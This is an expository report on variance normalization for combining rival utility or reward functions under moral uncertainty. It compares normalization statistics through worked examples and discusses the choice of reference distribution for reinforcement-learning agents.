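# Variance normalization of candidate utility functions and the choice of reference distribution

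## Why rival utility functions need a common scale

Variance normalization is a method for combining several utility functions when nobody knows which one is right. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better, and an agent with a single utility function picks the action with the highest expected number. An agent with several candidates can multiply each function by its probability and add the results, but each function has its own unit, and the sum depends on those units. Variance normalization removes this dependence by rescaling the functions so that they all have the same variance, or statistical spread. Moral philosophers developed the method for people undecided between ethical theories. It later spread to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards.

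In this report, a *value hypothesis* is a candidate utility or reward function that the agent thinks may be the right one, and the agent's *credence* in it is the probability the agent assigns to its being right. Philosophers instead refer to a moral theory and its choice-worthiness function, which measures how strong the reasons are for choosing each option.

### Acting on several hypotheses at once

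The simplest rule for an uncertain agent is to follow the most probable hypothesis and ignore the rest. Its one real attraction is that the agent never has to compare units. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reject it, partly because it depends on how one counts hypotheses. Suppose someone has 40% credence in a non-consequentialist view and 60% in utilitarianism, so she acts as a utilitarian. Then she notices that her utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and that she has 30% credence in each. The non-consequentialist view is now the most probable hypothesis, so her choice changes even though she has learned nothing that bears on the case.

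Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, propose counting two views as one if the agent is certain they will never recommend different acts. The book's counterexample is a person with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 variants of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse-off count for more. Under the rule, she must act as a utilitarian even though 98% of her credence is in prioritarianism.

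Acting on the favourite hypothesis also ignores how much is at stake. In a case from MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), a doctor has one vial of a drug and three patients with the same disease, a human and two chimpanzees. She gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the first, chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, and on the second, it counts as much as human welfare. Curing the human is worth 100 on both hypotheses. Curing both chimpanzees is worth 0 on the first and 200 on the second. Splitting the drug would almost cure the human and half-cure the chimpanzees, which is worth 99 on the first and 199 on the second. The expected values are 100, 100 and 149, so she should split the drug, even though this is not the best option on either hypothesis.

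The general rule is to choose the action a with the highest value of

Σ p_i · u_i(a),

where p_i is the credence in hypothesis i and u_i(a) is the expected utility of the action if that hypothesis is right. In the doctor's case the sum makes sense because both hypotheses measure value in the same thing, the health of a human patient. Most pairs of hypotheses offer nothing so convenient.

### The arbitrary unit

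A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function represents an agent's preferences among outcomes and gambles with numbers. If u represents those preferences, so does ku + c for any positive number k and any constant c, because it ranks every outcome and gamble in the same order. The choice of k and c therefore makes no difference to an agent with one utility function. But if an agent decides by adding two utility functions together, multiplying one of them by a larger k gives it more influence over the decision.

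An agent's work can end in poor service, good service or a rare third outcome, and the agent is unsure which of two utility functions is right. It gives credence 0.9 to hypothesis H1, on which good service is worth 1 and the other two outcomes 0. It gives credence 0.1 to hypothesis H2, on which the third outcome is worth 1 and the other two 0. Weighted by credence, good service scores 0.9 and the third outcome 0.1, so the agent prefers good service. Multiplying H2's function by 100 would not change the choices of an agent certain of H2, but it raises the uncertain agent's score for the third outcome to 10, so that agent now prefers the third outcome.

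*Intertheoretic utility comparison* (Armstrong, 2018) shows how severe this problem can be with real theories. Average utilitarianism measures a population by its average welfare, and total utilitarianism by the sum. An agent has 99% credence in average utilitarianism and 1% in total utilitarianism. In an otherwise empty universe, it can create either one person with welfare 2 or a thousand people with welfare 1 each. The first option scores 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 2. The second scores 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, so total utilitarianism determines the choice despite having only 1% of the credence.

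Armstrong then adds an option with ten thousand people at welfare 0.000001 each. He also adds a theory, "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average welfare by two to the power of the population, and gives it a credence of 10^−100 per cent. Average and total utilitarianism both rank the new option last, but it is still chosen, because two to the power of ten thousand has about three thousand digits and multiplying by the credence removes only a hundred or so. A hypothesis *dominates* when an agent's choice follows it even though the other hypotheses hold most of the credence.

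Could one find the right exchange rate by looking at cases where the answer seems clear? MacAskill tries this for average and total utilitarianism at equal credence. Option A is N people at welfare 100, option B is 10N people at 99, and option C is 1,000N people at 1. On either theory B achieves 99% of the best available value, so it looks like the sensible hedge whatever N is. But let one unit of average welfare count for M units of total welfare. B then beats A only if M is below 890N, and beats C only if M is above roughly N/10. At M = 100 the hedge survives until N reaches about 980, after which C wins, and no other fixed M works for every N either. (MacAskill's own arithmetic has a slip here. The two populations in the thesis, N = 1 and N = 1,000, do share a band of workable rates, from about 102 to 890. Populations that differ by a factor of ten thousand share none.)

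Another way to put the theories on one scale is to use a judgment that both share. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so perhaps the value of saving the second life can serve as the common unit. MacAskill and colleagues test this on two patients who would each gain nine years from a drug, with the square root of years lived as the prioritarian measure. If the patients are 16, saving the second is worth 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian. If they are 64, it is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but √73 − √64, about 0.54, to the prioritarian. The exchange rate is 9 in the first case and about 16.5 in the second, with no reason to prefer either.

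A commenter under Armstrong's post suggested scaling every theory so that one dollar has the same value in each. The commenter also noted that this gives absurd results for a theory on which money hardly matters, because scaling up the value of a dollar inflates everything else in the theory. Using a broad basket of resources would soften this problem. Armstrong replied that the value of a marginal dollar is a local property of a utility function, so two nearly identical functions can get very different weights.

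### The procedure

Variance normalization looks at the whole function instead of one favoured comparison. It has three steps.

1. Choose a *reference distribution* D, a probability distribution over the things that the utility functions score. These may be states, outcomes, options or whole policies (a policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every state).
2. For each hypothesis, compute the mean μ_i of u_i under D and the standard deviation σ_i = √E_D[(u_i − μ_i)²], which measures how far values typically lie from the mean. The variance is σ_i².
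3. Choose the action with the highest value of Σ p_i · u_i(a) / σ_i.

D is used only in the second step. It need not match the agent's forecast of an action's outcomes, which enters separately through u_i(a). But some D is necessary, because the variance of a utility function is not well defined without a measure over the options, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

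MacAskill and colleagues describe the calculation as subtracting the mean and then dividing by the standard deviation, which gives what statisticians call a z-score. The subtraction makes no difference to the choice. Written out, the sum of weighted z-scores is

Σ p_i (u_i(a) − μ_i) / σ_i = Σ (p_i/σ_i) u_i(a) − Σ p_i μ_i/σ_i,

and the last term is the same for every action. The means therefore drop out, and the formula in step three leaves them out from the start.

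Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the arbitrary unit. If u_i is replaced by k·u_i + c, its standard deviation becomes k·σ_i, so the normalized function changes only by the constant c/(k·σ_i), which again affects all actions alike. A function that gives everything the same value has σ_i = 0, so it cannot be normalized this way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such a function as it is, since it cannot affect the choice on any scale.

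What remains, as long as D stays fixed, is one ordinary utility function:

U(a) = Σ w_i u_i(a), with w_i = p_i/σ_i.

The agent is then a standard expected-utility maximizer with constant exchange rates between the things its hypotheses value, at least until new evidence shifts its credences. A hypothesis's weight w_i depends on both its credence p_i and σ_i, and halving σ_i increases the weight exactly as much as doubling p_i.

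Armstrong's case looks very different after this normalization. If D gives the three options equal weight, purely for illustration, the single person with welfare 2 now scores about 2.42, the thousand people about 1.23 and the ten thousand almost nothing. Exponential utilitarianism still assigns enormous utilities, but its standard deviation is also enormous, so dividing by it cancels their size.

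### One agent, two reference distributions

The same calculation is less reassuring for the agent with the rare third outcome. Each of its utility functions is 1 on a single outcome and 0 elsewhere. If that outcome has probability q under D, the function's standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)).

Under a uniform D, each of the three outcomes has probability one third. Both functions then have the same standard deviation, about 0.47, so after normalization the choice depends only on the credences, and good service wins by 9 to 1. D could instead follow observed frequencies, with poor service making up 0.5 of the record, good service 0.499 and the third outcome 0.001. H1's function then varies a good deal, but H2's function is 0 almost everywhere. Its standard deviation is therefore small, and dividing by it makes the function's nonzero values large.

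| Reference distribution | σ for H1 | σ for H2 | Score of good service | Score of third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.471 | 0.471 | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| Frequencies 0.5, 0.499, 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.032 | 1.80 | 3.16 |

When D is the frequencies in the data, the agent pursues the third outcome whenever it can achieve that outcome as reliably as good service. H2 determines this choice with only 10% of the credence, and about 6% would have been enough. Both rows use the same hypotheses, credences and possible outcomes, and differ only in D. If the third outcome were even rarer in the data, H2's weight would be larger.

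### What the common scale is for

Whether the result of 1.8 against 3.2 is sensible depends on what normalization is supposed to achieve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three possible aims, which they explain using the older problem of comparing utility between people.

Normalization may be interpreted as a factual claim that two people's utilities have the same spread, and that equal normalized differences in utility are equally important under two value hypotheses.

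Normalization may deliberately depart from the true relative strengths of the utility functions. For example, one person, the philosophers' "utility monster", might have preferences far stronger than everyone else's, and we might scale them down so that this person does not settle every collective decision. Similarly, there may be a true rate of exchange between two moral theories at which nearly every decision is momentous according to one of them, and we may decline to use that rate because it gives that theory too much influence.

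Alternatively, there may be no fact about how the rival utility functions compare. The agent still has to act, so normalization supplies a common scale. Similarly, an election in which every voter scores the candidates from 0 to 10 produces a result without assuming that each voter's 10 reflects an equally strong preference.

The correction and the made-up scale both rest on *equal say*, the aim that hypotheses with equal credence have equal influence on decisions. Equal say is much weaker as a guide to the facts about how theories compare. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. He argues that if little is at stake in a situation according to some theory, an accurate representation of the theory should show that. The 2020 paper reports that its authors disagree about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare, and it takes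 no side on which aim is right. The 2020 book does take a side, reserving the method for theories that have no common unit.

The rare-outcome example seems to count against the factual reading, at least when D comes from a record of events, because how often an outcome has occurred is not obviously evidence of how much it would matter if H2 were true. If normalization only divides influence between hypotheses that have no common unit, the second row of the table does not show a mistake about value. It may still show a poor division, since the agent acts on the hypothesis it thinks nine times less likely.

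### Where the method came from

Ted Lockhart made the first proposal of this kind for moral uncertainty in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). Lockhart's rule gave every theory's best available action the same value, and did the same for every theory's worst. Lockhart defended it as fair competition among theories, comparing it to giving each voter one vote. Sepielli replied that the choice of best and worst was arbitrary. Amartya Sen had made the same complaint in 1970 about a corresponding rule for comparing people.

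The case for normalizing by variance first appeared in a manuscript by Cotton-Barratt (2013), *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences*. Its results belong to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, but they grew out of conversations about moral uncertainty. MacAskill based a 2014 thesis chapter on them and named the resulting decision rule *variance voting*. The rule normalizes the utility functions by variance, then adds them with credences as weights. The journal paper and the book followed in 2020. Armstrong, who had worked on the problem with the same group, was less convinced and wrote that the group had found no normalization clearly superior in every way.

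Also in 2020, Ecoffet and Lehman extended the problem to learning agents in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They developed algorithms that balance reward functions on incomparable scales and tested them on multi-step moral dilemmas.

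## Why variance rather than range or another measure of spread

Dividing a utility function by its standard deviation removes the arbitrary unit, but so does dividing by almost any other measure of spread. Lockhart's rule divides by the range, the distance from the best utility to the worst. Sen and Sepielli each argued that this choice is arbitrary by naming an alternative that looked just as fair. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares their alternatives with three new ones and tentatively concludes that variance has the best claim to give hypotheses equal say.

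### Six statistics on four shapes

For a utility function u and a reference distribution D, the candidates are:

- the range, which is the highest value minus the lowest;
- max-mean, the highest value minus the mean, which Sepielli mentioned as an alternative to the range;
- mean-min, the mean minus the lowest value (Sen's version gives the worst option 0 and makes all the values sum to 1, which comes to the same thing if every function covers the same number of options);
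- the variance σ², or equivalently the standard deviation σ;
- the mean absolute deviation from the median, E|u − m|, where m is the median value;
- the mean absolute difference, E|u(X) − u(Y)|, where X and Y are two independent draws from D.

With only two equally weighted options, all six lead to the same decision, because each is a fixed multiple of the gap between the options' values. With more options, they can lead to different decisions, depending on how each function's values are distributed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare them on four shapes of function, illustrated here with ten equally weighted options and values from 0 to 1. A two-cluster function has five options at 1 and five at 0, like a moral view that sorts actions into permissible and impermissible and draws few distinctions within either group. A function with rare extremes has one option at 1, one at 0 and eight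 at 0.5. Of the other two shapes, one has a single terrible option among nine good ones, and the other has a single excellent option among nine bad ones.

The table gives the distance between the best and worst options after dividing by each statistic. A larger number means the hypothesis has more influence on the choice between those options.

| Statistic | Two clusters | Rare extremes | One terrible option | One excellent option |
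|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Mean-min | 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean absolute difference | 2 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Max-mean gives the function with one terrible option nine times the influence of its mirror image, and mean-min does the reverse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both because they see no reason to treat rare disasters and rare triumphs differently. The range treats them alike, but it gives the two-cluster function as large a gap as the function with rare extremes, even though ordinary choices put the whole range at stake under a two-cluster hypothesis and almost never put more than a small fraction of it at stake under a hypothesis with rare extremes.

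### Sophie's lie

Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which value is bounded, with ten billion happy lives at the upper bound and ten billion lives of agony at the lower bound. She has 1% credence in an absolutist view on which lying is always wrong. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying.

If both hypotheses have the same range, the wrongness of one lie on the absolutist view equals the whole distance between the utilitarian bounds. A family of four accounts for about two ten-billionths of that distance, so Sophie must not lie. According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, she must not lie even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. Range normalization is meant to give hypotheses equal influence, but it makes absolutism dominate nearly every decision in which it forbids something.

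Whether variance does better depends on how much weight D gives to the extreme outcomes. Suppose that the absolutist view forbids half of all options by weight, so that permissible and impermissible actions are two standard deviations apart. Sophie should then lie if the utilitarian function has a standard deviation below about 198 lives. But variance squares deviations, and the bounds are ten billion lives from the middle, so giving each bound a probability of 2 in 10^16 is enough to raise the standard deviation to that threshold. The mean absolute deviation from the median does not square deviations, so with that measure each bound could have a probability of about 1 in 10^8 before Sophie had to tell the truth.

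So the case counts heavily against range and somewhat in favour of the unsquared measures over variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not draw such strong conclusions from cases. They say that intuitions about the four shapes do not settle the choice between variance and the two absolute measures, and they look for a more exact definition of equal say.

### Distance from indifference

A hypothesis under which all options are equally good has a constant utility function, so it has no influence on any choice. One way to measure the influence of other hypotheses is by how far their utility functions are from a constant one.

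With two options, A and B, a utility function is a point in the plane. The value of A is its horizontal coordinate and the value of B its vertical one. The indifferent functions form the diagonal line on which the coordinates are equal. The shortest path from a point to this line meets it at a right angle, where both coordinates equal the function's mean. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues plot three theories:

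| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | −4 | 3 | 4 |
| Value of B | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Mean | −1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Distance from the diagonal | 3.54 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Standard deviation | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

For T1, the values lie 2.5 below and 2.5 above the mean, so the distance from the diagonal is √(2.5² + 2.5²), about 3.54. Equal say now means that the three functions are equally far from the diagonal, which we achieve by dividing each by its standard deviation. T1 and T2 then both put B two units above A, although their original gaps were 5 and 1, and T3 puts A two units above B.

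The same construction works for n options, with a point in n-dimensional space and a line of indifferent functions through it. The distance is

√(Σ (u_i − μ)²) = √n · σ.

The paper's appendix equates this distance with the standard deviation, omitting a factor of √n. The two are proportional, so the error is harmless as long as every function covers the same n options. It could matter for the paper's preferred version of the method, *broad normalization*, which measures spread across all the decisions the agent might face rather than only within the decision at hand (*narrow normalization*). The paper favours doing this by averaging the statistic over those decisions, and averaging distances instead of standard deviations would give extra weight to decisions with many options.

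A larger gap in the argument is its choice of straight-line distance, since other metrics lead to other statistics. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate, the nearest indifferent function is constant at the median, and the distance is n times the mean absolute deviation from the median. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, the nearest indifferent function is constant at the midpoint between the best and worst values, and the distance is half the range.

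The choice of metric affects how much each function is rescaled. Take one function with the values 10, 0, 0, 0 and another with 10, 10, 0, 0. Their straight-line distances from indifference are 8.7 and 10, so equalizing them stretches the first function about 15% more than the second. Measured by summed differences, the distances are 10 and 20, so equalizing them stretches the first function twice as much as the second. Measured by the largest difference, both distances are 5, so the two functions are scaled equally.

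These three are the most natural members of an infinite family of metrics. Under any of them, a function and its mirror image are equally far from indifference, which is enough to exclude max-mean and mean-min. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour Euclidean distance because it alone treats all directions in the space alike. They concede that it is not obviously the right metric here, which seems correct. All three metrics stay the same when options swap places, which is a desirable symmetry. But treating all directions alike also requires distances to stay the same under rotations that mix one option's value with another's, and it is hard to say what such rotations have to do with influence on a choice.

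### Voting power

A second definition of equal say comes from voting theory, where a voter's power is the chance that her vote is decisive if every combination of the others' votes is equally likely. Value hypotheses have credences instead of single votes, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask what happens when a hypothesis gains a very small amount of credence, p.

Let S be the agent's combined utility function beforehand, and T the normalized function of the hypothesis that gains credence. The new combined function is (1 − p)S + pT. The theorem treats S as random, and it needs five assumptions:

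- S varies smoothly, so that the difference S(A) − S(B) has a probability density.
- Relabelling the options does not change the distribution of S.
- That distribution has positive density almost everywhere, so it excludes no pattern of utilities.
- Whether one option turns up in a decision is independent of which others do.
- A technical bound keeps the average effect across all decisions finite.

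Suppose T puts option A above option B by d. Adding T changes the agent's ranking of the pair only if S puts B above A by less than pd/(1 − p). For small p, the chance of this is about f(0) · p · d, where f is the density of S(A) − S(B), so it is proportional to how far apart T puts the two options.

A flip changes the decision only if it involves the option that was on top. The chance of a near-tie among three options shrinks with p², so for tiny p it is enough to consider pairs. Relabelling the options makes no difference, so f(0) is the same for every pair in a decision of a given size. The total chance of being decisive is therefore proportional to the sum of |T(A) − T(B)| over all pairs. To give every hypothesis the same chance of being decisive, every function must have the same mean absolute difference.

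That count treats every flip alike, but on utilitarianism, getting a decision right matters far less when a pinprick is at stake than when a million deaths are. If we weight each flip by how much the hypothesis gains from it, each term is multiplied by d again and becomes f(0) · p · d². The sum is now over squared differences, and the mean squared difference between two independent draws is exactly twice the variance, so hypotheses have equal say in this sense when their variances are equal.

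The gain needs a unit, and the lack of a common unit was the original problem. The theorem requires that a hypothesis's gains be measured on the same scale that the agent uses to decide. The 1/σ scaling depends on this requirement. If one measured gains as a share of each hypothesis's own range, the same reasoning would multiply each function by its range divided by its variance instead of by 1/σ.

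Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find it more natural to count the size of a victory as well as its probability, and they note that variance is the only statistic supported by both the geometric and voting-power arguments. Range and the mean absolute deviation from the median are supported only by the geometric argument, and the mean absolute difference only by the voting-power argument. This is a respectable case for variance, but the geometric argument depends on using the straight-line metric, and the voting-power argument depends on measuring gains in the agent's own scale. Someone with a different idea of influence could reject either choice.

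### The weights inside both arguments

Both arguments require a weight for each option. In the geometric argument, every option is an axis with the same unit of length, which amounts to a uniform reference distribution. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that this symmetry is an assumption. One can drop it by giving option i a weight D_i in the sum, with the weights adding to 1. The distance √(Σ D_i (u_i − μ)²) is then the standard deviation under D, and the factor of √n disappears.

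In the voting theorem, the weight of an option is the probability that it appears in a decision. The theorem therefore supports equal variance under one particular D, the agent's prior expectation of which choices it will face. It does not directly support equal variance under another distribution, such as one over the states in a data set. The last step of the proof also assumes that the number of options in a decision is independent of which options they are, which the five assumptions do not guarantee.

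The statistics also differ in how strongly they respond to D. Take again the agent with 10% credence in H2, which values only the rare third outcome. With the recorded frequencies as D, the scores are:

| Statistic | Score of good service | Score of third outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation | 1.80 | 3.16 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.80 | 50 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 1.80 | 100 |

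If a function is 1 on an outcome of small probability q and 0 elsewhere, its range is 1 whatever q is. Its standard deviation is close to √q, its mean absolute difference is close to 2q, and its mean absolute deviation from the median is q. Rare extremes have little effect on the two absolute measures, so normalizing by either one divides a function that has such extremes by a small number. This is why the absolute measures did best in Sophie's case and why they give H2 by far the most power here, though the effect is desirable only for Sophie's utilitarianism. Variance is a compromise between the absolute measures and the range, and it is not obvious that any single statistic could get both cases right.

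### Do hypotheses deserve equal say?

All of this assumes that giving theories equal say is worthwhile. Sepielli objects that one cannot be unfair to a theory. MacAskill and colleagues accept this objection when theories have a common unit, and they give several examples to support it.

One example compares a utilitarian view that counts only humans with another that also counts each animal at half the value of a human. The possible outcomes are an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 animals. Their values are 0, 100 and 100 on the humans-only view and 0, 100 and 500 on the other. The natural reading is that humans matter equally on both views and that more is at stake on the second. Variance normalization with equal weights on the three outcomes instead makes the 100 humans worth 2.12 on the humans-only view and 0.46 on the other, so humans matter less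 on the view that also values animals.

In another example, a man named Meursault drifts into nihilism. He first stops believing that art has value, then that other people's interests give him reasons, and finally that his own happiness matters. He seems to see less and less at stake. But normalization scales up whatever value remains after each loss, so the total at stake stays the same until the last step, when it drops to zero.

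Two theories can also differ only in their stakes. A woman who believes that her family's welfare matters more than that of strangers might come to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally. She could get there by lowering the value of her family or by raising the value of strangers. The two resulting theories rank all options and gambles in the same way, but more is at stake in everything on the theory that raises the value of strangers. MacAskill and colleagues call it an amplified version of the other. No statistic of a utility function can distinguish the two theories, because their utility functions differ only in their unit.

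One reply is that theories with no common unit have no true stakes for normalization to distort. Giving theories equal say then sets a scale without favouring a particular kind of theory. For Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, the underlying idea is that if someone is very confident in a theory, a good decision rule should not generally recommend acts that are very bad according to that theory.

The paper illustrates this with a person who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the rest of her credence to a near-absolutist view, on which one may lie only for a benefit as great as saving 10^100 lives. If both theories value a life equally, the near-absolutist view adds the equivalent of 10^94 lives to the case against any lie, so she may not lie even to save billions. The paper calls this conclusion perverse. But the two theories in the example share a unit, the value of a life, so the reply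 about missing units does not apply, and avoiding the conclusion would mean overriding a real comparison because its results are unwelcome.

MacAskill and colleagues are much less willing to do that in the later book. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until calculations made this look remote, it would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, and nobody would have responded by treating the end of the world as less bad. They think one moral theory may likewise dominate others when the stakes really are comparable across theories, so the case for giving theories equal say applies only when they aren't.

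Agents may lack opinions about relative stakes less often than it seems. The book suggests that someone unsure how prioritarianism compares with utilitarianism could spread her credence over many prioritarian theories with different units, giving more to the plausible ones. She could then take an ordinary expectation without normalizing. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* favours a more radical approach, in which the agent assigns credences directly to how choice-worthy each option might be, without first sorting them into theories. Carr lists Lockhart's range rule among the existing solutions and notes that all of them face objections, but does not discuss variance. Both proposals require the agent to have opinions about relative stakes, so an agent that really has none still faces the original problem.

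Even for that agent, equal say does not single out variance, because equal say can be defined in other ways. Leicht (2023) proposes giving every theory the same total to distribute across the options, as in elections where each voter has a fixed number of points to spread over the candidates. A total depends on where zero is, and a von Neumann-Morgenstern function has no fixed zero. If the worst option gets 0, the proposal becomes Sen's rule, which has the bias between mirror images shown in the table of shapes.

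### Armstrong's case for range

Armstrong reaches the opposite verdict in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. He takes the options to be whole policies, and the value of a policy to be its expected utility. He compares five of the statistics, leaving out the mean absolute deviation from the median, and checks which formal properties each has. Range, variance and the mean absolute difference treat a function and its mirror image alike, while max-mean and mean-min do not. Only the range is unaffected by duplicates of existing policies. Armstrong's main worry is that variance and the mean absolute difference respond to information that is irrelevant on every hypothesis.

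A small example reproduces the effect. An agent will face one of two equally likely situations, and in each it must choose between a right and a wrong action. A right choice is worth 1, but on hypothesis X only the choice in the first situation matters, and on hypothesis Y only the choice in the second. There are four policies, and if they have equal weight, both utility functions have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the agent also reads a proposal in the second situation, written in blue or black ink with equal probability, there are eight policies, because the action can now depend on the colour. The ink has no bearing on value, but Y's standard deviation falls to about 0.18, because the four new policies are right for one colour and wrong for the other. Y's weight under variance normalization therefore rises by 41%. The range of both functions stays at 0.5, so normalizing by range would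 leave their weights unchanged.

Armstrong argues that an agent then cannot ignore irrelevant details, because the world contains countless details like ink colour and someone has to decide which ones count. A suitable D could cancel the effect, for instance by giving no weight to policies that depend on the ink, but then whoever chooses D has to make that decision.

He supports range more on formal grounds than out of conviction. He sees no clear reason why the worst policy should affect a hypothesis's weight, and he finds max-mean more appealing because it measures the distance from a random policy to the best one, which is what an agent with a single goal tries to cover. He also says he does not fully understand what variance normalization means, and reports that Cotton-Barratt had shown that it resists strategic misrepresentation in some circumstances.

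His setting makes Sophie's case less extreme. If the range covers only the policies Sophie could follow, and none of them is likely to affect ten billion lives, the utilitarian function has a far smaller range and her family counts for far more. So the range also depends on a reference class, even though it ignores the weights within that class.

One commenter on the post objected that the range makes behaviour depend on extremely remote possibilities. Another pointed out that an agent usually cannot enumerate all its policies, so a measure that works from samples, probably some kind of variance, would be better. The second point seems strong for any agent that has to compute its weights. A modest sample usually gives a fair estimate of a standard deviation, unless rare extremes account for most of it, but may miss the best and worst policies.

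### Irrelevant options and undefined variance

Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, grants that variance normalization has unusually attractive properties but raises two difficulties. One is that a utility function may have no finite variance. For example, if an option worth 2^k has probability 3/4^k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the mean is 3 but the variance is infinite. The range is also infinite, but both absolute measures are finite. Variance can handle many unbounded theories that the range cannot, which MacAskill and colleagues count in its favour, but the absolute measures can handle more of them.

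The other difficulty Tarsney raises is sensitivity to options that nobody would choose. In one example, an agent faces a million options and is unsure which of ten theories is right. All ten agree that only the first hundred options are serious candidates. Nine rank the rest from better to worse, and the tenth is indifferent among them. The theories provide only rankings, so under each theory an option's score is the number of options below it minus the number above it.

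Because the tenth theory gives nearly all options the same score, its standard deviation is small, and dividing by it gives that theory about 58 times the weight of any other with the same credence. Tarsney concludes that the option the tenth theory ranks highest is certain to win even if the theory has only 1% of the credence. This is slightly too strong, because if the other nine theories rank the hundred candidates in exactly the opposite order, the tenth needs about 1.7%. If the other nine disagree among themselves, 1% can be enough. In both cases, the scores given to options that no one would take determine the choice among the serious ones.

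Equalizing the range instead gives the tenth theory only about twice the weight of each of the others, which is an argument for Armstrong's side. Equalizing the mean absolute difference gives it more than 3,000 times the weight, and equalizing the mean absolute deviation from the median gives it about 5,000 times.

Tarsney gives a second case in which using the range instead of the standard deviation does not help. Ten theories assess nine reasonable options and one terrible one. On five of them, the terrible option falls short of the best by about ten times as much as the next-worst option does. On the other five, it falls short by about ten billion times as much. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves the second group with almost no influence over the choice among the nine reasonable options, merely because it places the option that every theory ranks last much further below the others.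 All six statistics have this problem, since one sufficiently extreme value can inflate any of them.

How serious these difficulties are depends on whether the normalization is narrow (across the options on the menu) or broad (across all possible options). Under narrow normalization, adding a hopeless option to the menu can reverse the choice among the others. Tarsney thinks this sensitivity to irrelevant options is a powerful objection to narrow normalization but arguably no problem for broad normalization. Undefined variance is a remote possibility on a short menu but perhaps unavoidable across all possible options.

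Gustafsson raises a further objection in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. He argues that following the most probable theory can lead someone through a series of choices that is worse in expectation, on every theory she takes seriously, than the opposite series, and that variance normalization has the same problem. With fixed credences, this can happen only if the weights change between choices. An agent that keeps one set of positive weights maximizes a single utility function, and any plan that is better on every hypothesis also has a higher weighted sum. Narrow normalization recalculates the weights for every new menu, so it is vulnerable to the objection. To avoid it, the agent has to measure spread over a reference distribution that stays the same across decisions.

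## Measuring spread over states, trajectories or policies

For an agent that makes a single choice, the reference distribution is naturally defined over the available options. For an agent that acts over many steps, it could be defined over states, trajectories or policies, and a candidate utility function can have a large spread over one of these and a small spread over another.

Reinforcement learning describes such an agent with a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step, so a value hypothesis is now a reward function. Rewards t steps ahead count for γ^t of their face value, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. The agent can measure variance over

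- rewards on single steps, R(s, a, s′);
- totals along whole trajectories, Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1});
- the values of the actions open in a state, where the value of an action is the expected total from taking it and then following some fixed policy;
- the expected totals of whole policies, J(π).

### The workshop and the weather

An agent works for two days in a windowless workshop, and each day it makes either a chair or a table. The weather is fine on both days or wet on both, with equal probability. On hypothesis W, each fine day is worth 10 and each chair is worth 1. On hypothesis T, each table is worth 1 and nothing else has value. The agent has 90% credence in W and 10% in T. There is no discounting, and all sequences of furniture are equally likely under D.

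| D ranges over | σ for W | σ for T | Weighted value of a chair | Weighted value of a table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 5.02 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Trajectory totals | 10.02 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Action values in a state | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Policy values | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.27 | 0.14 |

In the first two rows the agent makes tables, although it is 90% sure that chairs are better. The weather accounts for nearly all of W's variance, and dividing by that variance shrinks the value of a chair along with the value of a fine day. Using trajectory totals makes this worse, because the weather persists and its two contributions add up, while the two furniture choices are independent and partly cancel.

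Measuring spread over policies avoids this problem. The agent has four possible plans, and their expected totals on W are 10, 11, 11 and 12. The weather contributes 10 to each total, so it does not affect the variance.

Armstrong settles on policies by ruling out worlds and histories in a companion post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison outcomes strategies and utilities*. Suppose one action leads to a known world and the other to a complicated lottery over many worlds. An agent with a single utility function needs only two numbers, the value of the known world and the expected value of the lottery. Armstrong thinks it would be perverse if the values of the individual worlds started to matter once the agent became unsure of its utility function. Measuring over histories of observations and actions is better but includes many extremely unlikely histories. Policies are what the agent really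 controls, as *Intertheoretic utility comparison* puts it, and any part of a utility function that no policy affects does not count toward the spread.

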